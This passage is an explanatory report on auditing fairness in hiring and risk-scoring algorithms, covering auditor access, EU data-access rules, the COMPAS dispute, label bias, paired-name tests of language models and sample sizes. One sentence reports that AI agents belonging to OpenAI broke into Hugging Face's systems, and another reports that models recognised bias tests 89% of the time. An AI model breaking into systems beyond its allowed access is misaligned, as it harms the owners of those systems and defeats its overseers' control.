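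Another neural network played the auditor. It learned to estimate the gap by studying 1,155 of the classifiers along with their true gaps, and the researchers then tested it on 253 classifiers it had not seen. They varied three things together:

- the number of queries behind each estimate, from 4 to 100;
- the size of the auditing network, from 500 to 200,000 parameters, as a measure of computing power;
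- access, starting with the yes-or-no prediction, then adding the raw score, and then each of three internal layers.

With an auditing network of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, or 4 to 10 percentage points on a gap that runs from 0 to 1. A larger network cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

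The explanation is that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The main limit is how many outputs it has. If an auditor makes *n* queries, half for each group, and the model answers yes about half the time, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.25 ÷ (*n*/2) + 0.25 ÷ (*n*/2)) = 1 ÷ √*n*.

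That is 0.5 with four queries, 0.1 with a hundred and 0.01 with ten thousand. Looking inside the model does not enlarge the sample.

The researchers used a separate set of 1,500 small classifiers to test whether an auditor could tell that a reported answer was the model's own answer to the query. They scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With yes-or-no outputs alone, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the model's raw score raised the auditor's result by 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. A yes or no carries no information about the query that produced it, so the auditor could spot a wrong answer only if it already knew the model. The internal values do carry such information,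 and the layer nearest the input probably keeps some that later layers lose.

A third task, detecting lies by four large language models, showed yet another pattern. Almost all the benefit of access to the models' internals came from a single layer. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internals. But when Goyal and colleagues tested auditors with full access on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

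The explanation for the fairness result should hold for a deployed hiring tool, since selection rates are averages of outputs there too. The figures will not carry over, because a résumé screener may process thousands of words, whereas these classifiers take five numbers. The reported figures also come from the best of 64 runs at each setting, so an auditor with one attempt would probably do worse. The benefit of computing power is partly a product of the design, because the auditing network had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap that a human auditor can calculate by subtracting one average from the other.

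The most important difference is the sample. Goyal and colleagues drew the auditor's queries from the same distribution they used to define the true gap, so the sample was representative by design. An auditor of a hiring tool has to find out who applies, and usually depends on the company for that information.

An auditee can shape what an auditor sees, so the auditor should choose the sample itself, either by drawing it from the complete list of applicants or by writing its own inputs. It should also be able to check where the evidence came from, for instance by sending queries through the interface that customers use or by comparing a sample of the vendor's records with employers' records. A contract or a law can guarantee both rights without giving the auditor a copy of the model.

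### Agreements, public interfaces and donated data

Auditors usually get the deepest access by contract, as in the audit of pymetrics, but the company can negotiate narrow terms. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

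When a company offers a public interface, an auditor can test the system without negotiating access, but only while the interface remains available. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. An interface built for researchers may also give a distorted picture. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the data researchers can retrieve differ from what ordinary users see, because platforms decide which formats, account types and past records to include. Hiring tools often have no public interface, since vendors sell them to employers.

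Users can also donate their own data. A job applicant knows only their own result, but the results of a few thousand applicants could reveal a pattern. But volunteers are not a random sample, and people who suspect unfair treatment may be more likely to come forward. Companies can also resist. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithm under pressure from Instagram's owner, Meta.

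If donated records don't include the model's decisions, auditors can try to train a copy of the model. When Zaccour and colleagues simulated this using the records of people on parole in Georgia, auditors needed about 160% more data than the original audit set to get similarly reliable estimates. They also needed to know the type of model and its settings. Zaccour and colleagues warn that a copy based on poorer information would very probably give misleading results.

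The law sometimes requires public agencies to release records. ProPublica, an American news organisation, used a public records request for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Other researchers got case records from a US immigration risk-assessment tool through court orders. But after a court challenge in 2020, the British government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm and never released further information about it. Freedom-of-information laws also rarely apply to private employers.

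### Testing without permission in the United States

Researchers who want to test a job website on their own initiative may need to create fictitious applicants, which terms of service commonly forbid. Until recently they also risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and some prosecutors had treated violating a website's terms as breaking this law.

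A group of academics and a media company challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. Two of them, the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to test employment websites for race and sex discrimination with false profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington held that violating a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. Because this made the planned research lawful under the act, the court dismissed the case as moot and did not decide whether the Constitution protected the research. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether breaking a limit on access that exists only in a contract can ever violate it.

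These rulings do not stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract. The analytics firm hiQ persuaded an appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the hacking law, but in 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. These promises would protect researchers who can already reach a system, but would do little for an auditor who needs a vendor's internal records. Companies with more to hide would also have less reason to make the promises if they are voluntary.

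### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone further by giving researchers a right to data from the largest online services under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes. For publicly accessible data, such as public posts, researchers apply directly to the platform. For other data, they apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers", and the regulator then sends the platform a formal request on their behalf.

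Researchers have been able to request public data from platforms since 2023, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evidence that platforms delay or refuse these requests. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* reports that platforms also make researchers complete application forms that impose conditions beyond those in the Digital Services Act. The European Commission has begun to enforce the rules, and X was the first company it fined under the act. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported.

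The vetted route opened in October 2025 and is more demanding. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a team's application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened, and after about 80 working days the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven counts. The applicants worked full-time at universities but failed to prove their status because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also not sufficiently justified the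 data and the periods they asked for. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment was only advisory and Irish law governed the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that applicants should treat the process as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

Not every research group can apply for platform data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants, and need grants to pay for the time and legal help an application requires. Applicants must also describe precisely the data they want without knowing what a platform holds. The 2025 rules require platforms to provide inventories of their data, which should help, but do not specify which categories of data platforms must make available.

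Before the route opened, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator that they planned 602 requests in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after it opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The two figures may not measure the same thing, since one project can seek data from several platforms, but the shortfall is large. Even after approval, a platform can contest the regulator's request or ask for changes, and mediation may follow, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

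Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines that reach about 45 million people in the EU each month. LinkedIn is on the list, and the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A researcher could ask for data on whether LinkedIn shows certain jobs to women less often, because the risks covered by the act include harm to fundamental rights. A company that sells résumé-screening software to employers would normally fall outside Article 40, however many applicants it scores.

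The EU's AI Act classes such software as high-risk but gives outside researchers no comparable right. Public authorities can demand documents and data from the provider, but a university or campaign group has to rely on the provider's consent or on another law.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that auditors could expose their trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and California's privacy law allows businesses to keep trade secrets out of the risk assessments it requires. The objection is weak for a basic fairness audit, because the auditor can measure selection rates without seeing the code or the weights. Goyal and colleagues also found that seeing more of the model added little.

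The objection is stronger when an auditor needs the internals to explain a disparity or to check that answers are genuine. One solution is to let the auditor run any analysis on the company's computers without being able to copy the model. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that even black-box access carries some risk, because outsiders can use a model's answers to infer how it works or to train an imitation. Capping queries would reduce that risk but make estimates of a fairness gap less precise.

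Privacy is a more serious concern, because a fairness audit needs individuals' records along with sensitive details such as race. Companies can protect people by removing columns, releasing only totals, or supplying synthetic records that imitate the statistical patterns in the real ones. Zaccour and colleagues tested these methods on the parole data and census records of low-income New Yorkers.

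Totals worked well for estimating disparities between groups. The researchers added random noise to each group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions, a technique called differential privacy, which makes it hard to infer anything about one person. With more than 5,000 records, the estimates stayed reliable even under strong privacy protection. With 1,000, reliable estimates required less noise and therefore weaker privacy protection. But an auditor with only totals cannot investigate the cause of a disparity or examine a group that the company did not count separately.

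All four generators of synthetic records that the researchers tried understated disparities, and the data from one, PrivBayes, showed equal treatment whether the real disparity was small or large. Removing columns was sometimes harmless, but if the auditor had to rerun the model on the records, losing one important input could hide a large disparity. Auditors seldom have a full list of a model's inputs, so they may not notice that one is missing.

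Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing noisy totals by default and giving auditors confidential access to real individual records. The strictest privacy controls would then apply to what the auditor publishes, and the company would not have to degrade the evidence before the audit.

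## Choosing the fairness measure and the test data

An auditor with full access to a system can still reach different verdicts depending on which measure of fairness it chooses. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, the software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

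| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

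ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled higher risk. A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in hiring a positive is usually a recommendation. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased, because its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was taking the view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the results look very different to a wrongly labeled defendant.

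An auditor could also have objected under the four-fifths rule. Only 41% of Black defendants received the favourable label, low risk, compared with 65% of white defendants. The resulting impact ratio of 0.63 is below the rule's threshold of 0.8, though it doesn't account for who went on to reoffend.

### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had their arithmetic right. As Chouldechova (2016) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, four of the quantities in the table are tied together by an identity:

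FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

As in the table, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.

Suppose that a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people, and that the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other. In the first group 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 65% of them, or 325. These must be 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 217 people who do not reoffend. That is 43% of the 500 who do not. In the second group 400 people reoffend, the tool correctly flags 260, and it wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, or 29%. The formula gives the same answers:

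(0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.65 = 0.43

(0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.65 = 0.29.

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people in the first group who would not reoffend are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. A developer could equalise the error rates instead, but flags would then be less reliable in the second group. If the false alarm and miss rates were both 35% in each group, 65% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 55% in the second.

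Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. A given score should mean the same probability in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and people who do not reoffend should also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The proof holds for any method of scoring, including a judge's estimates.

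The consequences of a decision can help auditors choose a fairness measure, since mathematics alone does not determine the choice. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label leads to a harsher penalty, the gap between two groups' average penalties, among people who do not reoffend, equals the added penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 30 days in custody, the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points would mean about six more days on average for Black defendants who did not reoffend than for white defendants who did not. If the label led to help, as the risk score used by US federal probation officers is meant to, the more worrying error would be failing to flag someone who needed it.

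The same conflict arises in hiring if a larger share of men than of women meet the employer's standard for "qualified". An employer may want recommended women and men to be equally likely to do the job well, while a qualified woman will want the same chance of a recommendation as a qualified man. Because a vendor can commission whichever test its tool will pass, the auditor should commit to a measure before seeing the results, explain the choice, and publish the counts so that others can calculate other measures. ProPublica's critics could do so because ProPublica released its data.

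### Predicting the wrong target accurately

In all the COMPAS figures, reoffending means a new arrest. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference in reoffending rates, and some apparently correct predictions are partly predictions of police behaviour. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised this possibility about another risk score.

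An algorithm used in the United States shows how much the choice of target can matter. Health systems use it to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically became candidates for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for a decision.

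At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Because access to care was unequal, less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

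The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have passed it. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared its scores with a separate measure of health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the case as a well-known example of label bias, in which the outcome a model learns to predict is a distorted measure of what its users care about.

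The error could also be fixed. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the disparity in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, although PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports 84%.

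A résumé screener that has learned to imitate managers who preferred men can have the same fault. It may predict the managers' choices equally well for both sexes and still pass over better-qualified women. To detect this, an auditor needs evidence of job performance that does not come from those managers, and few employers have it.

### New York's measure for scoring tools

Under New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, the regulator chooses the measure. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires selection rates for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity. Many tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no, and for these the rule uses a "scoring rate". According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the auditor finds the median score of all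 applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share.

Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median amounts to assuming that the employer takes the top half of applicants, but the disparity may be much larger at a higher cut-off. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, illustrate this with two groups that both average 50, one with tightly clustered scores and the other with widely spread ones. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, for instance, half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. But about 14% of the spread-out group scores above 65, compared with 0.6% of the clustered group, so the ratio at that cut-off is about 0.04.

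The differences were smaller in real data. Filippi and colleagues examined ten models that a recruitment company had trained, using the scores of 77,460 candidates and the company's actual cut-off of 50 points out of 100. They looked at sex and ethnicity for each model, which gave 20 comparisons. In four of these, using the median instead of the actual cut-off changed whether at least one group passed the four-fifths rule. In three of the four, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the actual cut-off but not at the median. In one model, for example, the ratio for candidates of two or more races was 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the actual cut-off. In the fourth, a group's ratio was below 0.8 only at the median.

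Filippi and colleagues, who work for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, propose two measures. One averages the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio reaches 0.8. Both show differences that the median hides, but they give weight to cut-offs that no employer would use. When the employer has a fixed cut-off, calculating the ratio there is better, as Filippi and colleagues acknowledge. The median is a reasonable fallback for a vendor whose customers use different cut-offs, and it at least stops the vendor from choosing the most flattering one. Publishing the ratio at several cut-offs, such as the top 50%, 20% and 5%, would also prevent that and would give employers a figure closer to their own practice.

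### Purpose-built benchmarks

The result also depends on the test cases. An auditor can build a benchmark, a fixed set of cases in which each person's group and the right answer are known, as Gender Shades did with photographs of faces. The auditor can then choose cases without the company having a say, include enough people from a small group to measure the error rate for that group, and test competing products on the same cases.

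A benchmark cannot show how often errors occur in actual use, because real users and conditions may differ from those in the test set. Once the benchmark is public, developers can train on it or tune their products to it, so scores may improve mostly because the products fit the test better rather than because they are fairer.

Hiring tools are also hard to audit because nobody knows the correct decision for most applicants, so researchers sometimes use data from another field. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests a method for auditing hiring software on the COMPAS data and on census records in which an income above $50,000 stands in for advancing to the next stage. Neither data set contains job applications. Such a test can show that a method works as designed, but not how large the disparities in hiring tools are.

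### Paired applications

Auditors can also write pairs of applications that are identical except for a signal of the applicant's group, usually the name. Economists developed this method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, fictitious applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and, for each one, wrote four pairs of applicants matched on education, work history, age and sex. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to give the applicant a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

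Only pairs in which the two applicants receive different answers reveal a preference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 1,396 such pairs. The white-sounding name won in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points. Two more leaned the same way, but the gap was not significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four showed no detectable gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

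A paired test is especially useful for identifying a cause. The two applications differ only in the name, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. The auditor needs only black-box access and does not have to decide who is qualified. The test can also detect gaps far too small to breach the four-fifths rule. If a model approves 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. In a more selective process with approval rates of 9% and 6%, the same three-point gap would breach the rule, with a ratio of 0.67.

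But groups differ in more than their names. If a screener penalises career breaks, both versions of a résumé with a break will lose the same number of points, and the auditor will find no difference between the man and the woman, even though the penalty would fall mostly on women among real applicants. In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus warn that experiments of this kind can therefore underestimate discrimination. Language models can also infer a person's group from cues other than a name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and in which the prose of résumés revealed applicants' groups after researchers had removed identifying details.

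The form of the question may affect a model's answer as much as the name does. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. On the yes-or-no question, the average gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error ruled out gaps larger than about half a point. Many of the gaps Gao and colleagues found were larger. The two studies shared only one model and used different applications, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

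Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models could usually identify an obvious test. When four candidates had identical applications, the models ranked them equal every time, whether the candidates differed in race or in a hobby. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a test of bias 89% of the time, without any hint. This fell to 2% when the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the applications. Real candidates are never identical, so ties between identical applications are weak evidence of how a model would treat them, and only the disguised version could provide useful evidence about rankings. In that version, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any racial group.

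Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could detect disparities by planting artificial ones in the triage rankings. They reliably recovered large ones but not the smallest, so finding no difference does not rule out a small bias. Rewording the instructions at first seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. They then noticed that the Black and white names in this part of the study were on different applications. When they compared matching applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. Auditors who use paired applications should therefore try several question formats, vary the order of candidates, plant a known disparity and check that the pairs match.

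### Records of real decisions

Records of real decisions reflect the employer's actual cut-off and the full range of differences between groups, including career breaks and dialect. They are therefore well suited to calculating an impact ratio, which measures the combined effect of those differences. ProPublica and Obermeyer et al. both used records, and had the added advantage of knowing what later happened to the people in them.

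Records are much weaker evidence about causes. If a tool selects fewer women, the cause may be sex, something correlated with sex, or a difference in qualifications. Equal selection rates do not rule out bias either. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the biases cancel out in the total but still harm individuals. Combining data from different jobs can also hide a disparity or create one.

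Errors in the records affect some measures more than others. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and estimated from a sample of 400 cases that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a larger problem. ProPublica applied the two-year cut-off incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changed the predictive values but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. ProPublica's main finding still held, but its predictive values needed correcting.

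With hiring tools, the auditor also must trust whoever supplies the records. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) complain that New York's law allows data from any place and period. The mix of groups in some published audits makes them suspect that the data did not come from the city. They work for Eticas, which sells audits and software for complying with the law. They recommend using only relevant local data from the past 12 months. They also want regulators to examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth, running each system to verify the data, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

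An auditor can combine records with a paired test by taking real applications, changing the signals of group membership and running them through the tool again. Barach's method does this by replacing attributes such as sex and race with those of the more favoured group and flagging every decision that changes. In the census data, reviewers who looked at the 5% of decisions with the strongest signal would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if they had chosen cases by group membership. That comparison favours the method, because people count as harmed if their result changes in this same test. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because supposedly neutral features such as education and working hours were also correlated with group membership.

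### Inferring race from names and addresses

Auditors need to know which group each person belongs to, but applicants often do not say. Recorded labels also vary in meaning. Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' own descriptions of their race, while ProPublica used the sheriff's office's classifications.

If there are no labels, an auditor can estimate race from a surname and an address. The usual method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and then adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, ignoring other groups, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

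(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67.

An auditor who labels as Black everyone whose probability of being Black is above one half would be wrong about a third of such applicants. The method is better at identifying people in groups with distinctive surnames, including many Hispanic and Asian Americans, than at telling Black from white Americans, who share many surnames.

Random errors in labelling people's group make the groups' selection rates look more alike than they are. Suppose a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, so the true impact ratio is 0.75. If a fifth of the people in each labelled group really belong to the other, the auditor will measure rates of 38% and 32%, a ratio of 0.84, and the tool will appear to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

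In practice the errors are more common among some applicants, such as Black applicants who have surnames common among white people and live in mostly white areas. The tool may treat these applicants differently from other Black applicants, which can make the measured gap too large or too small. Using the probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group avoids some of the misclassification but doesn't solve this problem. An auditor can estimate the error by asking a random sample of applicants to state their race and comparing the answers with the inferred labels, although those who answer may not be typical.

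Paired tests use names to suggest an applicant's race or sex, rather than to guess it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, takes 320 first names from lists based on voter registration and mortgage records, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and adds surnames from the census. Because the applicants are invented, the labels describe only what a name suggests and cannot be wrong about anyone's true identity. But a name may also suggest social class or foreign birth, and the auditor cannot be sure which of these signals affected the model's output.

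### Who chose the objective

Some critics think the most important question is who has power over the system, which better measures and data would not answer. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen the system's objective may certify an unequal policy. A welfare system could make errors at equal rates for every group and still be needlessly punitive. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Their main example is the health-cost algorithm.

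One advantage of a narrow measure is that other people can check it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call the impact ratio a limited and even misleading test of fairness, but they understand why New York chose it, because an auditor can calculate it for a working system without knowing who was truly qualified. A second analyst can also recompute the ratio, but no comparable check exists for a judgement that a system's purpose is legitimate. A broad question with no agreed standard also gives an auditor paid by the company more room to reach a favourable answer.

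The health-cost case supports this reply better than it supports the objection. Obermeyer and colleagues used an outcome measure, the number of illnesses among patients with the same score, to show that the algorithm had the wrong objective. An auditor who judged the algorithm by its own target, cost, would have missed the problem. Measurement cannot settle whether a welfare agency should score claimants at all, and Ragnedda and Ruiu are right to look to the people affected for that decision. But part of their first question has a factual answer. An auditor can state which outcome the system predicts, what that outcome is supposed to represent and who chose it. Readers of such a statement would have known that the health algorithm was predicting costs.

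## How much data an audit needs and how sure its result can be

An auditor sees only some of the people a tool will ever assess, so chance affects every selection rate the auditor calculates, even with a suitable measure and genuine records. In the earlier example, a screening tool recommended 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. A tool that favoured neither sex would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

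### Telling a disparity from chance

The one-in-six figure comes from a two-sample z-test, the usual check for chance. The auditor assumes that the tool selects men and women at the same underlying rate, estimates that rate by pooling the groups, and works out how far apart two samples would typically fall by chance. The tool recommended 90 of the 200 applicants, so the pooled rate is 0.45. The standard error of the gap, which measures its typical chance variation, is

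√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.070.

Dividing the observed gap of 0.10 by this figure gives z = 1.42. By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, because an even-handed tool would produce such a value only 5% of the time. This gap is therefore not significant. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.022 and z rises to 4.5. An even-handed tool would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 100,000 audits.

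A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". It gives a range of plausible values for the true ratio, calculated by a method that captures the truth in 95% of samples. Because ratios are lopsided, auditors work with their logarithms. The standard error of the log ratio is

√(0.6/40 + 0.5/50) = 0.158,

where 40 and 50 are the numbers of women and men selected, and 0.6 and 0.5 are the shares rejected. Dividing and multiplying 0.8 by e^(1.96 × 0.158), or 1.36, gives an interval from 0.59 to 1.09. The tool might recommend women little more than half as often as men, or it might slightly favour them. With 1,000 in each group the interval is 0.73 to 0.88. The auditor can then be almost certain that there is a disparity, but still can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths.

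Even if the records cover everyone who applied last year, the ratio is only an estimate of how the tool treats applicants in general, including next year's, which is what most readers want to know. A different 100 women with similar qualifications could easily have received 35 recommendations or 45. A vendor may object that there is no sample and therefore no sampling error, but that is true only when the ratio is used to describe last year's outcomes.

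### How many applicants are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. To detect a gap between true rates of 50% and 40% with that power, at the 5% level, an auditor needs this many applicants in each group:

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 390.

The 1.96 is the threshold, in standard errors, that a result must reach to count as significant. Adding 0.84 puts the expected result far enough above that threshold for 80% of samples to reach it.

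With 100 people in each group, the power is only about 29%, so roughly seven in ten audits of this tool would report no significant disparity even though it selects men at 50% and women at 40%. A finding of "no significant disparity" is therefore not evidence of fairness. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's evaluation of software that helps decide whether health insurance will cover a treatment. It makes the same point about its own z-tests and uses them only for initial screening.

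The sample an auditor needs grows quickly as the disparity shrinks. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 45% with 80% power takes about 1,560 people in each group, four times as many as for rates of 50% and 40%. The auditor also needs a larger sample when a tool selects few applicants. A tool that recommends 5% of men and 4% of women has the same impact ratio, 0.8, as one that recommends 50% and 40%, but detecting its gap with the same power would take about 6,700 applicants of each sex.

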